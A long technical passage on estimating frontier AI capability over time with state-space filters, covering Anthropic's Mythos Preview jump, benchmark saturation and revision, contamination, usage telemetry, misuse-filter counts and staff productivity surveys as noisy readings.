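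B lets the filter update its drift estimate without measuring the drift directly. If the drift is higher than the evaluator thought, the level will also be higher than predicted, so a reading above the forecast is evidence that both are higher. When a reading arrives, the filter adds P⁻ / (P⁻ + R) of the forecast error to its level estimate and B⁻ / (P⁻ + R) of the error to its drift estimate.

Suppose the drift in the running example starts at 1.1 points a month with a standard deviation of 0.3, so V is 0.09, and suppose B starts at 0 and U is 0.01. After three months, P⁻ is 7.9 and B⁻ is 0.30. The score of 105 raises the estimated drift only from 1.10 to 1.13. A score of 119.3, 16 points above the forecast, would raise the level to 110.8 and the drift to 1.38. As in the simpler filter, only the variances determine how the surprise is divided.

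The last option is to let the level move only when the developer has a new best model:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + sₜ (μ + jₜ)

Here sₜ is 1 in a month with a new best model and 0 otherwise, μ is the usual gain, and jₜ is the unpredictable part of the gain, with variance J. If the months with new best models are known, the ordinary filter still works, adding μ to the estimate and J to the variance only in those months. With μ at 3.3 and J at 3, if a new model has appeared by the third month, the prediction is 103.3 with a variance of 7, as before, and the reading of 105 gives an estimate of 104.0. If none has appeared, the prediction is still 100 with a variance of 4, and the same reading gives an estimate of only 101.5. A developer can use this equation because it knows when its models are ready. Outsiders usually don't, so a steady drift is more practical for them.

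The sizes of the jumps are harder to model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6. The later gains were much smaller: 2.4 points from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, then about 1.3 to Opus 5 and another 1.3 to Mythos 5.1. A J large enough to make the 8-point jump unsurprising would leave the filter far too uncertain after ordinary releases. It would be more accurate to assume that most jumps are small and a few are large. But then a single bell curve can no longer describe the level after a surprising score, and the evaluator has to compare several explanations for that score.

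### What Mythos Preview's score meant

In April 2026 Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier frontier models. This could have been because the score was too high, the level had made a one-time jump, or progress had sped up.

Anthropic's slope test, meant to detect a faster pace, fits one straight line to the frontier models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Opus 4.6.

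The ratios differ so much because the slope after the second of these breaks depends on only one new model, released two months later. Over two months, each point of error in that model's score changes the slope by 6 points a year. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview was later 156.19 to 162.84, a standard deviation of about 1.7. Noise alone could therefore easily have moved the slope by 10 points a year, which makes the ratio of 4.3 a poor estimate of the pace of progress.

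Later scores were more informative, because the three explanations predict different things. If the April score was simply too high, the next models should return to the old line. After a step they should run parallel to it, about 5.8 points higher, and if progress had become faster they should pull further away. At the old slope, a frontier gains 5.5 points between 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 1 September, the date of the Mythos 5.1 card. The three explanations therefore predict these differences between the two models' scores:

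| Explanation | Predicted gain, April to September |
|---|---|
| April score 5.8 points too high | −0.3 |
| One-time step, old pace afterwards | 5.5 |
| Twice the old pace from April | 10.9 |

The actual gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 was about 4.9 points. To keep each difference within a single fit, this adds the 2.4 from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, on the fit Anthropic used when it launched Mythos 5, to the 2.5 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, on the September fit. If the errors in the scores of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 are independent, the gain has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the errors are also normally distributed, the gain is between five and six times as likely under a step as under a doubled pace. It is less than twice as likely under a step as under a pace only 50% faster, which predicts a gain of 8.2.

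Anthropic gradually concluded that the trend line had shifted upward once. When it released Mythos 5, it argued that compounding gains would have carried the new model further from the trend, so the model's similar distance from the line pointed to a single upward shift. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score clearly above the old line. Opus 4.7 had been only about 1 point above it, and Opus 4.8 was also on trend. Anthropic still saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". In September it described the jump as "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

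Opus 4.7 would have misled an evaluator who fed every new model's score to the filter. Its score was near the old line, which would have made the April score look like an error. But Mythos Preview was still Anthropic's best model, and Opus 4.7's score didn't show how capable Mythos Preview was.

We can't rule out a lasting error from the AECI alone. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. If the selection favours all the Mythos-class models, their scores would stay above the old line just as they would after a real step. Other tests make that unlikely to be the whole explanation. For example, in a version of the Firefox test that Anthropic reported later, Mythos Preview produced a full working attack in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

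A step also doesn't fully explain what METR found at Anthropic. Adding 5.8 points to a normal year's gain of 13.6 makes the year's progress 1.4 times the normal amount, but METR's November assessment put the past year's progress at about twice the previous year's. METR had evidence that Anthropic has not published, and the readings above end in September. Anthropic has since released a newer model, which *Claude Fable 5.2* describes as Anthropic's most capable for technical work.

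The jump would not have stood out in the running example, where forecast errors after three months have a standard deviation of 4. An error of 5.8 points is only 1.5 standard deviations, and the filter would have added 2.5 points to its estimate. Yet Anthropic withheld this model from general release because of its capabilities. An evaluator who wants to notice such jumps needs more precise readings or a domain test on which the jump is larger.

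These equations cannot identify the cause of a change. Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that AI's own research had not driven the jump at Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people behind the advances, who credited human research. It also surveyed technical staff, who reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that effect. Cotra estimates that it would take a much smaller speed-up, about tenfold in total.

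### How soon a faster pace would show

Because Anthropic's threshold is about the pace of progress, an evaluator who wants to track it needs to estimate the drift, which takes longer than estimating the level. With two readings T months apart, the natural estimate is the difference between them divided by T. Its variance is

(2R + QT) / T²

In the running example, with R at 9 and Q at 1, it takes about ten months to separate a drift of 2.2 from one of 1.1 by two standard deviations. More readings would shorten the wait, but even with perfect readings it would be more than three months, because a few months of mostly positive process noise look the same as a higher drift.

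Ho and colleagues detected accelerations faster in simulations. They generated artificial models whose capabilities rose along a straight line that became steeper at a chosen date, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and estimated the capabilities from the scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the best models, letting the fit choose the date of the bend, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a set value. At moderate noise, they detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

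These conditions were favourable. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years, while Anthropic's line had only eight points up to Opus 4.6. The simulated capabilities were also scattered around a line, so an unusually capable model had no effect on later ones, whereas in a random walk with drift, an unusually large gain in one month raises the level permanently. The step at Mythos Preview persisted in later models, which fits the random walk better.

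The simulated test also raised many false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, the test still reported one 38% of the time on average, and from 14% to 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled. Even if the test never missed a real doubling, an alarm would raise that chance only to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to decide what to investigate and combining it with other evidence. Anthropic took one precaution of this kind. It refitted the index as it would have stood at each past release to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

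On real data, the same test found a bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The test would not have counted this as an acceleration, because the ratio of 1.95 was just below the twofold criterion. A tracker with a fixed drift would still have underestimated the capability after the bend. If the drift in the running example doubled to 2.2 points a month and the filter kept using 1.1, its estimate would settle 4.3 points too low with quarterly readings. A random walk that ignores the original drift has the same error. This is a good reason to let the drift change in a safety tracker, even though the drift estimate will be noisy.

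## Benchmark scores as readings

A benchmark result is a percentage, but the filter tracks a capability level in index points, so the score has to be converted. The running example skipped the conversion and treated the score as a reading of 105 with a variance of 9. To convert a score, an evaluator has to know how it depends on capability. The same relation determines how much an error in the score shifts the level.

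### From a percentage to a level

Ho and colleagues use this formula for every benchmark in their index:

score = σ(α (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is larger when the tasks are similar in difficulty, and scores then climb from near 0 to near 100% over a shorter range of capability.

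Solving for the capability gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose the benchmark in the running example has a difficulty of 105 and a slope of 0.1. The reading of 105 then comes from a score of 50%. The filter's forecast of 103.3 corresponds to a score of 46%, and a model at the danger threshold of 110 should score about 62%.

The evaluator has to estimate α and D from the scores of many models, but those scores don't determine the scale. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions, and so does adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their fitted curves explain 81% of the variation on average. They trust the curves less for new benchmarks, on which few models have done well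 yet. They think the fit overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are, which would make readings from them too high.

Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. If a developer's models are always unusually good at coding, a tracker that uses a coding benchmark to follow that developer will be biased, even if the errors look like noise across the industry.

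The formula closely resembles item response theory, a statistical method for exams that estimates the ability of the people taking a test together with the difficulty of its questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(a (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The curve is the same, but item response theory fits it to single questions. Ho and colleagues fit it to whole benchmarks because developers often publish only the overall score.

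METR's time horizons use the same curve, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the time a task takes people as the difficulty. A single overall score can't determine both the horizon and the slope. For benchmarks with only an overall score, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) assumes a slope of about 0.6 per doubling, the average on METR's own tasks. The slope drops out of the formula at a score of 50%, but it affects the estimated horizon at high scores. If every task took people the same time, a score of 95% would put the horizon 4.9 doublings above that time with a slope of 0.6, and 3.7 with a slope of 0.8.

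### How errors grow near saturation

To turn a small error in the score into an error in capability, divide it by the steepness of the curve at that point. Differentiating the formula gives the steepness:

α × score × (1 − score)

This slope is 0.25α at a score of 50% and 0.0475α at 95%. The same error in the score therefore causes an error in the capability estimate that is 0.25 / 0.0475, or about 5.3, times as large at 95% as at 50%. If the noise in the score stayed constant, a benchmark that measured capability to within 0.75 points at a score of 50% would measure it only to within 4 points at 95%.

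Some of the noise shrinks near the top, however. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally hard questions, and the only noise is luck in which of them the model gets right. This is binomial noise, the same kind as in counting heads in 100 coin tosses. Its variance is score × (1 − score) / 100, so its standard deviation falls from 5 percentage points at a score of 50% to 2.2 at 95%. After division by the steepness, the standard deviation of the capability is

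1 / (α √(100 × score × (1 − score)))

which grows only 2.3 times between the two scores. Item response theory leads to the same result. Hofmann and colleagues measure how much a question reveals about ability by its Fisher information, a² p (1 − p). This is a precision (one divided by a variance), so it adds up over the questions.

The difference between the two kinds of noise is even larger in the filter, because R is a variance. The table starts from the running example's R of 9 at a score of 50% and shows the gain for a prediction with a variance of 7.

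| Score | R with constant noise | Gain | R with binomial noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.44 | 9 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 22 | 0.24 | 14 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 69 | 0.09 | 25 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 249 | 0.03 | 47 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 5,739 | 0.001 | 227 | 0.03 |

Choosing the wrong kind of noise makes little difference at a score of 60%, but at 95% it makes R wrong by a factor of five. The actual noise probably falls between the two kinds. The part that comes from luck on individual questions must shrink as a model nears a perfect score, because there are few questions left on which it could be lucky or unlucky. Errors from a poor prompt or a model's particular strengths need not shrink as fast.

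Errors also become lopsided. On the benchmark with 100 questions and a slope of 0.1, one standard deviation of good luck at 95% raises the reading by 6.0 points, while equal bad luck lowers it by 3.9. Anthropic's index had a similarly lopsided interval for Mythos 5.1. The evaluator should calculate the steepness at the level the filter forecasts, not at the observed score, because otherwise lucky scores get a larger R than unlucky ones and the estimate ends up too low. The evaluator can also give the filter the score itself, using the steepness as H in the update equations.

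Scores on even hard benchmarks can reach this range quickly. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on it, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. The tier has had only 43 problems since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original set in June, so 98% means the model missed one. With a slope of 0.1, a second miss would have lowered the reading by 7 points. Solving the last problem would have made the reading infinite, because no finite capability corresponds to a perfect score. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on capability, which the ordinary filter cannot use.

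Choosing questions well can delay the problem. A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right, so Hofmann and colleagues give stronger models harder questions. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models, then tested six other models at many points during training. With ten questions per benchmark, their method reduced fluctuations between successive tests by 62% compared with an earlier way of choosing small subsets. Many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, so the method also avoids some faulty questions. But the method still needs questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

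When few hard tasks are left, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, yet the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve had been shallow to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks, and without them it was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%, which is a little over two months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Testing more models would not average this error out, because the choice of curve tends to shift all the strongest models in the same direction.

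Errors in the human times can also cause a bias, even if the times are equally likely to be too high or too low. METR estimates that 80% of its experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those with overestimated times, so the best models get credit for longer tasks than they completed. METR's rough correction lowers these models' horizons by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

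### A re-analysis of time horizons

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether better statistical methods would change METR's results. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible rising curve shared by all 26 systems. Their second, fuller model also accounted for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, similarities within families of related tasks, and correlation between repeated runs.

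To compare the models, the two researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both new models predicted better, on average, than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The three fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so an evaluator tracking those systems would get almost the same readings from any of the three.

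The result on repeated runs matters more for setting R. METR typically runs each task eight times per model. All the runs succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent, so a second run often repeats the result of the first. If the correlation between runs of a task were 0.5, eight runs would give only as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent runs. An evaluator who counted 228 tasks with eight runs each as 1,824 independent trials would set R far too low. After the first few runs of each task, adding new tasks reduces the noise much more than repeating the same ones.

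Repeat runs are still useful, because a model can get the same score by solving different problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but it solved only four of the same problems both times.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates shared 99.6% of their variation with METR's published horizons. METR's figures are therefore a good index of ability even where they are poor estimates of hours. This supports a filter that tracks the logarithm of the horizon, but a danger threshold given in hours is less well supported. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the upper limit of METR's tasks.

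### When the test itself changes

So far the benchmark has stayed the same, but in practice people revise it, run it with different software, leak its answers and discover faults in its grading. Such problems can make readings too high or too low. How the filter should handle an error of this kind depends on whether it changes from one reading to the next or persists. A larger R is right for errors that change, but it only slows the effect of one that persists. Suppose every quarterly reading in the running example is 4 points too high. With R at 9, the settled gain is 0.43 and the estimate is 3.6 points too high after a year. Raising R to 36 lowers the gain to 0.25 and the error after a year to 2.7 points, but with either value the error approaches 4 points over time.

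A new version of a benchmark usually causes a persistent error. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. On the new version, the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. A tracker that switched versions without adjusting for this would have counted the change for GPT-5 as a little over two months of progress, though the model was the same.

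In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) fitted a line to the horizons of seven systems before and after a benchmark revision, on a logarithmic scale. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the revision by subtracting the same amount from every model's log horizon.

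This slope depends heavily on old models. A line through METR's figures for the five models newer than GPT-4 has a slope of only about 1.03, and those models rose by 0.3 doublings on average. A tracker of the frontier could reasonably subtract 0.3 doublings as a first correction, though five models are too few to rule out a slope of 1.2. Costa calculates that detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. The best precaution is to run both versions on models chosen from across the range of capability. Any error left in the conversion will still bias all later readings alike, but by a smaller amount.

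Changes in elicitation can be larger still. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players must discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort with standard software, which lets it carry forward only its own notes. It scored 98.6% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. At a slope of 0.1, this change would raise the reading by 37 points, equal to almost three years of drift in the running example.

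If the quality of elicitation varies unpredictably from test to test, part of the error is noise and belongs in R. But poor elicitation can only hide ability, so it also biases readings downward on average. Switching to better testing software would then look like a jump in capability. An evaluator who improves the software should test at least one older model, and preferably several, with both versions, because the effect differs between models. When METR moved to new testing software and repeated its old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78.

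Faulty grading also biases scores, as does contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that these two biases led OpenAI to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

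These 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would be expected to score only about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, about 97% of what was fairly attainable, so the benchmark was much closer to saturation than it appeared. If α and D stayed the same, a curve with a ceiling of 100% instead of 84% would put the reading about 20 points too low at a slope of 0.1. The evaluator can correct this bias by lowering the curve's ceiling, but not by increasing R.

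Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description left out, which GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes. Deliberately training on the benchmark causes the same kind of error. Because newer models may have seen more of the answers, contamination can grow over time and look like progress, so the evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

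Questions that the developer has never seen can help check for contamination. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back, whereas contamination would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could access. Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant. With so few problems, the check can detect only very strong contamination.

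Replacing a bad benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. Some have tests so lax that incomplete solutions pass, so the benchmark's errors can raise scores as well as lower them. FrontierMath's June revision addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Correcting a benchmark is worthwhile, but the evaluator then has to convert between scores on the old and new versions.

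### Estimating capability from transcripts

When most models get nearly full marks, it may still be possible to distinguish them by the transcripts of how they solved the tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on past models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and counted a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. For each newer model, they used only transcripts of correct answers to saturated questions, so scores could not distinguish the models. From these transcripts they predicted the model's ability on the remaining, harder questions, and they compared the predictions with its ability as measured by item response theory.

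In the best method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts, one from the new model and one from an older model of known ability. Its mean squared error over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 was 0.26. Giving every new model the average ability of the older ones produced an error of 1.37, 5.3 times as large, and rating transcripts one at a time produced 1.01. Comparing pairs worked best in coding, with an error of 0.14 against 2.14. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and in cybersecurity, where the error was 0.26 against 1.39.

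A tracker would gain less than the 5.3-fold improvement, because its forecast already accounts for new models usually being better than old ones, which the simple method ignores. In cybersecurity, these transcripts could still provide a useful reading once the scores no longer do. The evaluator could convert the method's past squared error to the tracker's scale and use it as a first value for R.

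Outsiders would need a larger value if the developer hid the model's reasoning. Without the reasoning, the error in cybersecurity rose from 0.20 to 0.75. But comparing pairs of coding transcripts without the reasoning still beat the simple method every time on six closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The method did badly on early 2025, when models trained to reason at length before answering first appeared in the researchers' data. In mathematics, its mean squared error was 0.24 for three older-style models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, four to six times the typical error in the main test. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only about halved the squared error. With an R based on ordinary periods, the filter would therefore have given these readings far too much weight just as capability was rising sharply.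 Unremarkable transcripts from a new kind of model are weak evidence that its capability has not jumped.

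## Usage telemetry and incident counts as readings

A developer's usage logs and the public record of incidents depend on who uses a model and how much, as well as on what the model can do, because the tasks aren't fixed as they are in a benchmark. These numbers arrive daily and cost little to collect, but estimating a capability level from them takes more outside information than estimating it from a test score.

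### What goes into a count

Most of these readings are counts, such as the number of misuse alerts in a week or break-ins in a month. Three factors multiply to give the count that an evaluator should expect:

λ = E × r × q

Here λ is the expected count and E is the exposure (the amount of use, or the number of users or attackers). The rate, r, is the number of events per unit of exposure and may depend on capability. The last factor, q, is the chance that someone notices and records an event.

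The actual count varies around the expected count, λ. If the events are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. When λ is 100, the standard deviation is 10, so the count falls between 90 and 110 in about two months out of three.

A more capable model is more likely to multiply the rate than to add a fixed number of events. The natural assumption is therefore that the logarithm of the rate rises in a straight line with the latent level x:

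log r = a + b x

Statisticians call this a log link. The constant a sets the rate at level zero, and b is the slope. Putting this into the first equation gives

log λ = log E + a + b x + log q

If b is 0.1 in the running example, each extra point of capability raises the rate by about 10.5%. Suppose the count doubles in the three months after the scheduled evaluation. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so if exposure and recording stayed the same, the count implies progress of 0.69 / 0.1, or about 7 points. That would put the level at 107, well above the forecast of 103.3. But if twice as many people used the model, the rate per user has not changed, and the count implies no progress. The same is true if the developer's monitoring began to catch twice the share of events.

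No statistical method can identify the right explanation from the count alone, because the count depends only on the sum of the terms. The evaluator has to measure exposure and the chance of recording separately. Gradual changes are easier to miss than a doubling. If exposure grows by 5% a month and the evaluator treats it as constant, they will overestimate progress by 0.5 points a month, almost half the drift in the running example.

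Large counts also look more precise than they are. The standard deviation of a Poisson count's logarithm is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so a count of N has a measurement noise variance of

R = 1 / (b² N)

For 200 events, R is 0.5, which would give the count a gain of 0.93 in the running example, compared with 0.44 for the benchmark score. If the evaluator knows the exposure only to within about 30%, R rises by (0.3 / 0.1)², or 9, and the gain falls to 0.42. With counts in the thousands, nearly all the uncertainty comes from exposure and recording. If the evaluator gets the exposure wrong in the same direction every month, the error biases the capability estimate, and a larger R slows the buildup of that bias but doesn't prevent it.

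### What moves usage data

A developer can measure exposure in its own logs. It is harder to account for the several factors besides capability that change how people use a model, and these factors differ for each candidate reading.

| Reading | Why it might rise with capability | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | People give better models more work | Price, user growth, efficiency |
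| Length of delegated tasks | Users trust the model with longer jobs | Product changes, habits, type of work |
| Misuse-filter flags | More people attempt misuse that works | Filter changes, user growth |
| Account bans | Misusers find the model more useful | Enforcement rules and staffing |
| Staff productivity reports | The model speeds up more of the work | Wording of the question, choice of tasks |

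Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are the easiest of these to count and probably the hardest to interpret. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Better models probably caused some of that growth, but so did wider awareness of the tools. More efficient models can even lower token counts. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 matched or beat its predecessor on agentic coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task. If the saving came from using fewer tokens, tokens per task fell while capability rose. The lower cost would also have encouraged people to run more tasks.

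The length of delegated tasks seems to track capability more closely, since it resembles a time horizon, but it also depends on what users choose to delegate. The Decoder reported that after August 2025 people on Claude.ai moved back from delegating whole tasks towards working through them with the model. A tracker that used delegation as a reading would have lowered its capability estimate, though nothing suggests the models had become less capable.

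Ratios are better than raw totals because more usage alone doesn't raise them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the share of sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, in which the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, that share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The share can still change for reasons other than the agent's capability. Users bring different work from month to month, as Anthropic acknowledges, and another Claude model judges the sessions, so an upgrade to the judge could look like an improvement in the agent.

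The obvious telemetry for misuse is the number of conversations that a developer's safety filters flag, but this count mostly measures ordinary traffic and the filters' settings. Suppose a filter catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. Out of a million requests, 100 of them misuse, it flags 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If misuse doubled, the total would rise from 1,090 to 1,180, which at a slope of 0.1 is a gain of less than one point. If instead the developer halved the false-alarm rate, the total would fall to 590, which would register as a loss of 6 points.

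Developers change these settings. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 cause fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A customer who switched from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 but did the same work would therefore produce more flags. An evaluator can correct for this by running the old and new filters on the same sample of conversations, similar to the correction for a revised benchmark.

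Choosing a narrow category also helps. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored three kinds of cybersecurity use. Benign use is very rare in the category for prohibited activities, such as developing computer worms, but frequent in the category for dual-use work, such as finding vulnerabilities. A count of prohibited requests therefore includes fewer false alarms, but it is also smaller, so its relative Poisson noise is higher.

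The number of account bans is a poor reading of capability because it reflects human decisions as well as the filter's errors. A developer that hires more investigators will ban more accounts, and one operator may control hundreds of accounts. Evaluators can still learn who is misusing a model, and how, by reading the individual cases.

### Staff surveys and the pace of research

Employees' estimates matter most for the threshold on automated AI research, because they concern the work the threshold is about. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on projects they would have worked on anyway. *When AI builds itself* calls the claim plausible but says the true figure was probably somewhat lower. From a similar average, Anthropic estimated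 that AI had multiplied the overall pace of progress by less than two.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the fourfold figure means. Taken literally, it implies that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI models and having all its technical staff work four times as many hours. Few poll respondents have that comparison in mind.

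A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) suggests that answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster, but the median answers to three differently worded questions about how much more valuable it made their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. People use AI for things that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken days to build by hand, so the speed-up is large, but the dashboard adds little to the project.

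Even careful wording can't correct a mistaken impression. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought, on average, that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The models were much weaker than today's and the developers had little practice using them, so we can't infer the size of today's error from this result. Similarly, Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in their first weeks of using it, but follow-up showed that each was smaller than they had thought or of a different kind.

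If people always overestimated by the same factor, the error would cancel when an evaluator compared two surveys, but only if both asked the same question. An earlier Anthropic survey, from August 2025, found a self-reported productivity gain of 50%. It asked a different question from the March 2026 survey that produced the fourfold figure, so the 2.7-fold rise over those seven months is not a like-for-like comparison. METR asked one group about three dates in identical words and got medians of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. These three readings are not independent, because everyone answered in early 2026 and had to remember the first date and guess the last.

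The company can improve its surveys with little effort. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) recommended better framing, larger samples and finer answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In its own survey report, METR suggests asking managers about the value of their teams' work, because managers may be less biased than the people doing the work.

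A perfect survey would still leave the step from productivity to overall progress, which rises by less because computing power is limited. A simple assumption is that progress rises as a fixed power of the researchers' speed-up. The power then follows from how large a speed-up would be needed to double progress, and on that the published estimates differ widely:

| Estimate | Speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Progress if staff are twice as fast |
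|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| Cotra | 10× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| Anthropic | about 40× | 1.3× | 1.1× |

The top row uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa (2026) applied to Anthropic. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal view. The bottom row uses Anthropic's statement that doubling progress would need roughly ten times the observed uplift. If the fourfold answer is right, one estimate puts Anthropic above its threshold and the other two put it far below. An evaluator who feeds staff surveys to a filter should include this disagreement in the error, and the disagreement will persist from one survey to the next.

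### Code written and software released

Lines of code can be counted without relying on anyone's impression. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and Kwa tried to estimate the size of the overstatement.

Kwa's simplest model, a standard one in economics, treats research output as

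Y = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With β at one half, and no speed-up in anything else, eight times as much code gives √8, or 2.8 times as much research output. The result hardly changes if code can more easily, or less easily, replace other work. It does change if the code is different. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.8, and assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

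By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, that speedup is only about a quarter of the rise in code, even before correcting for wordiness.

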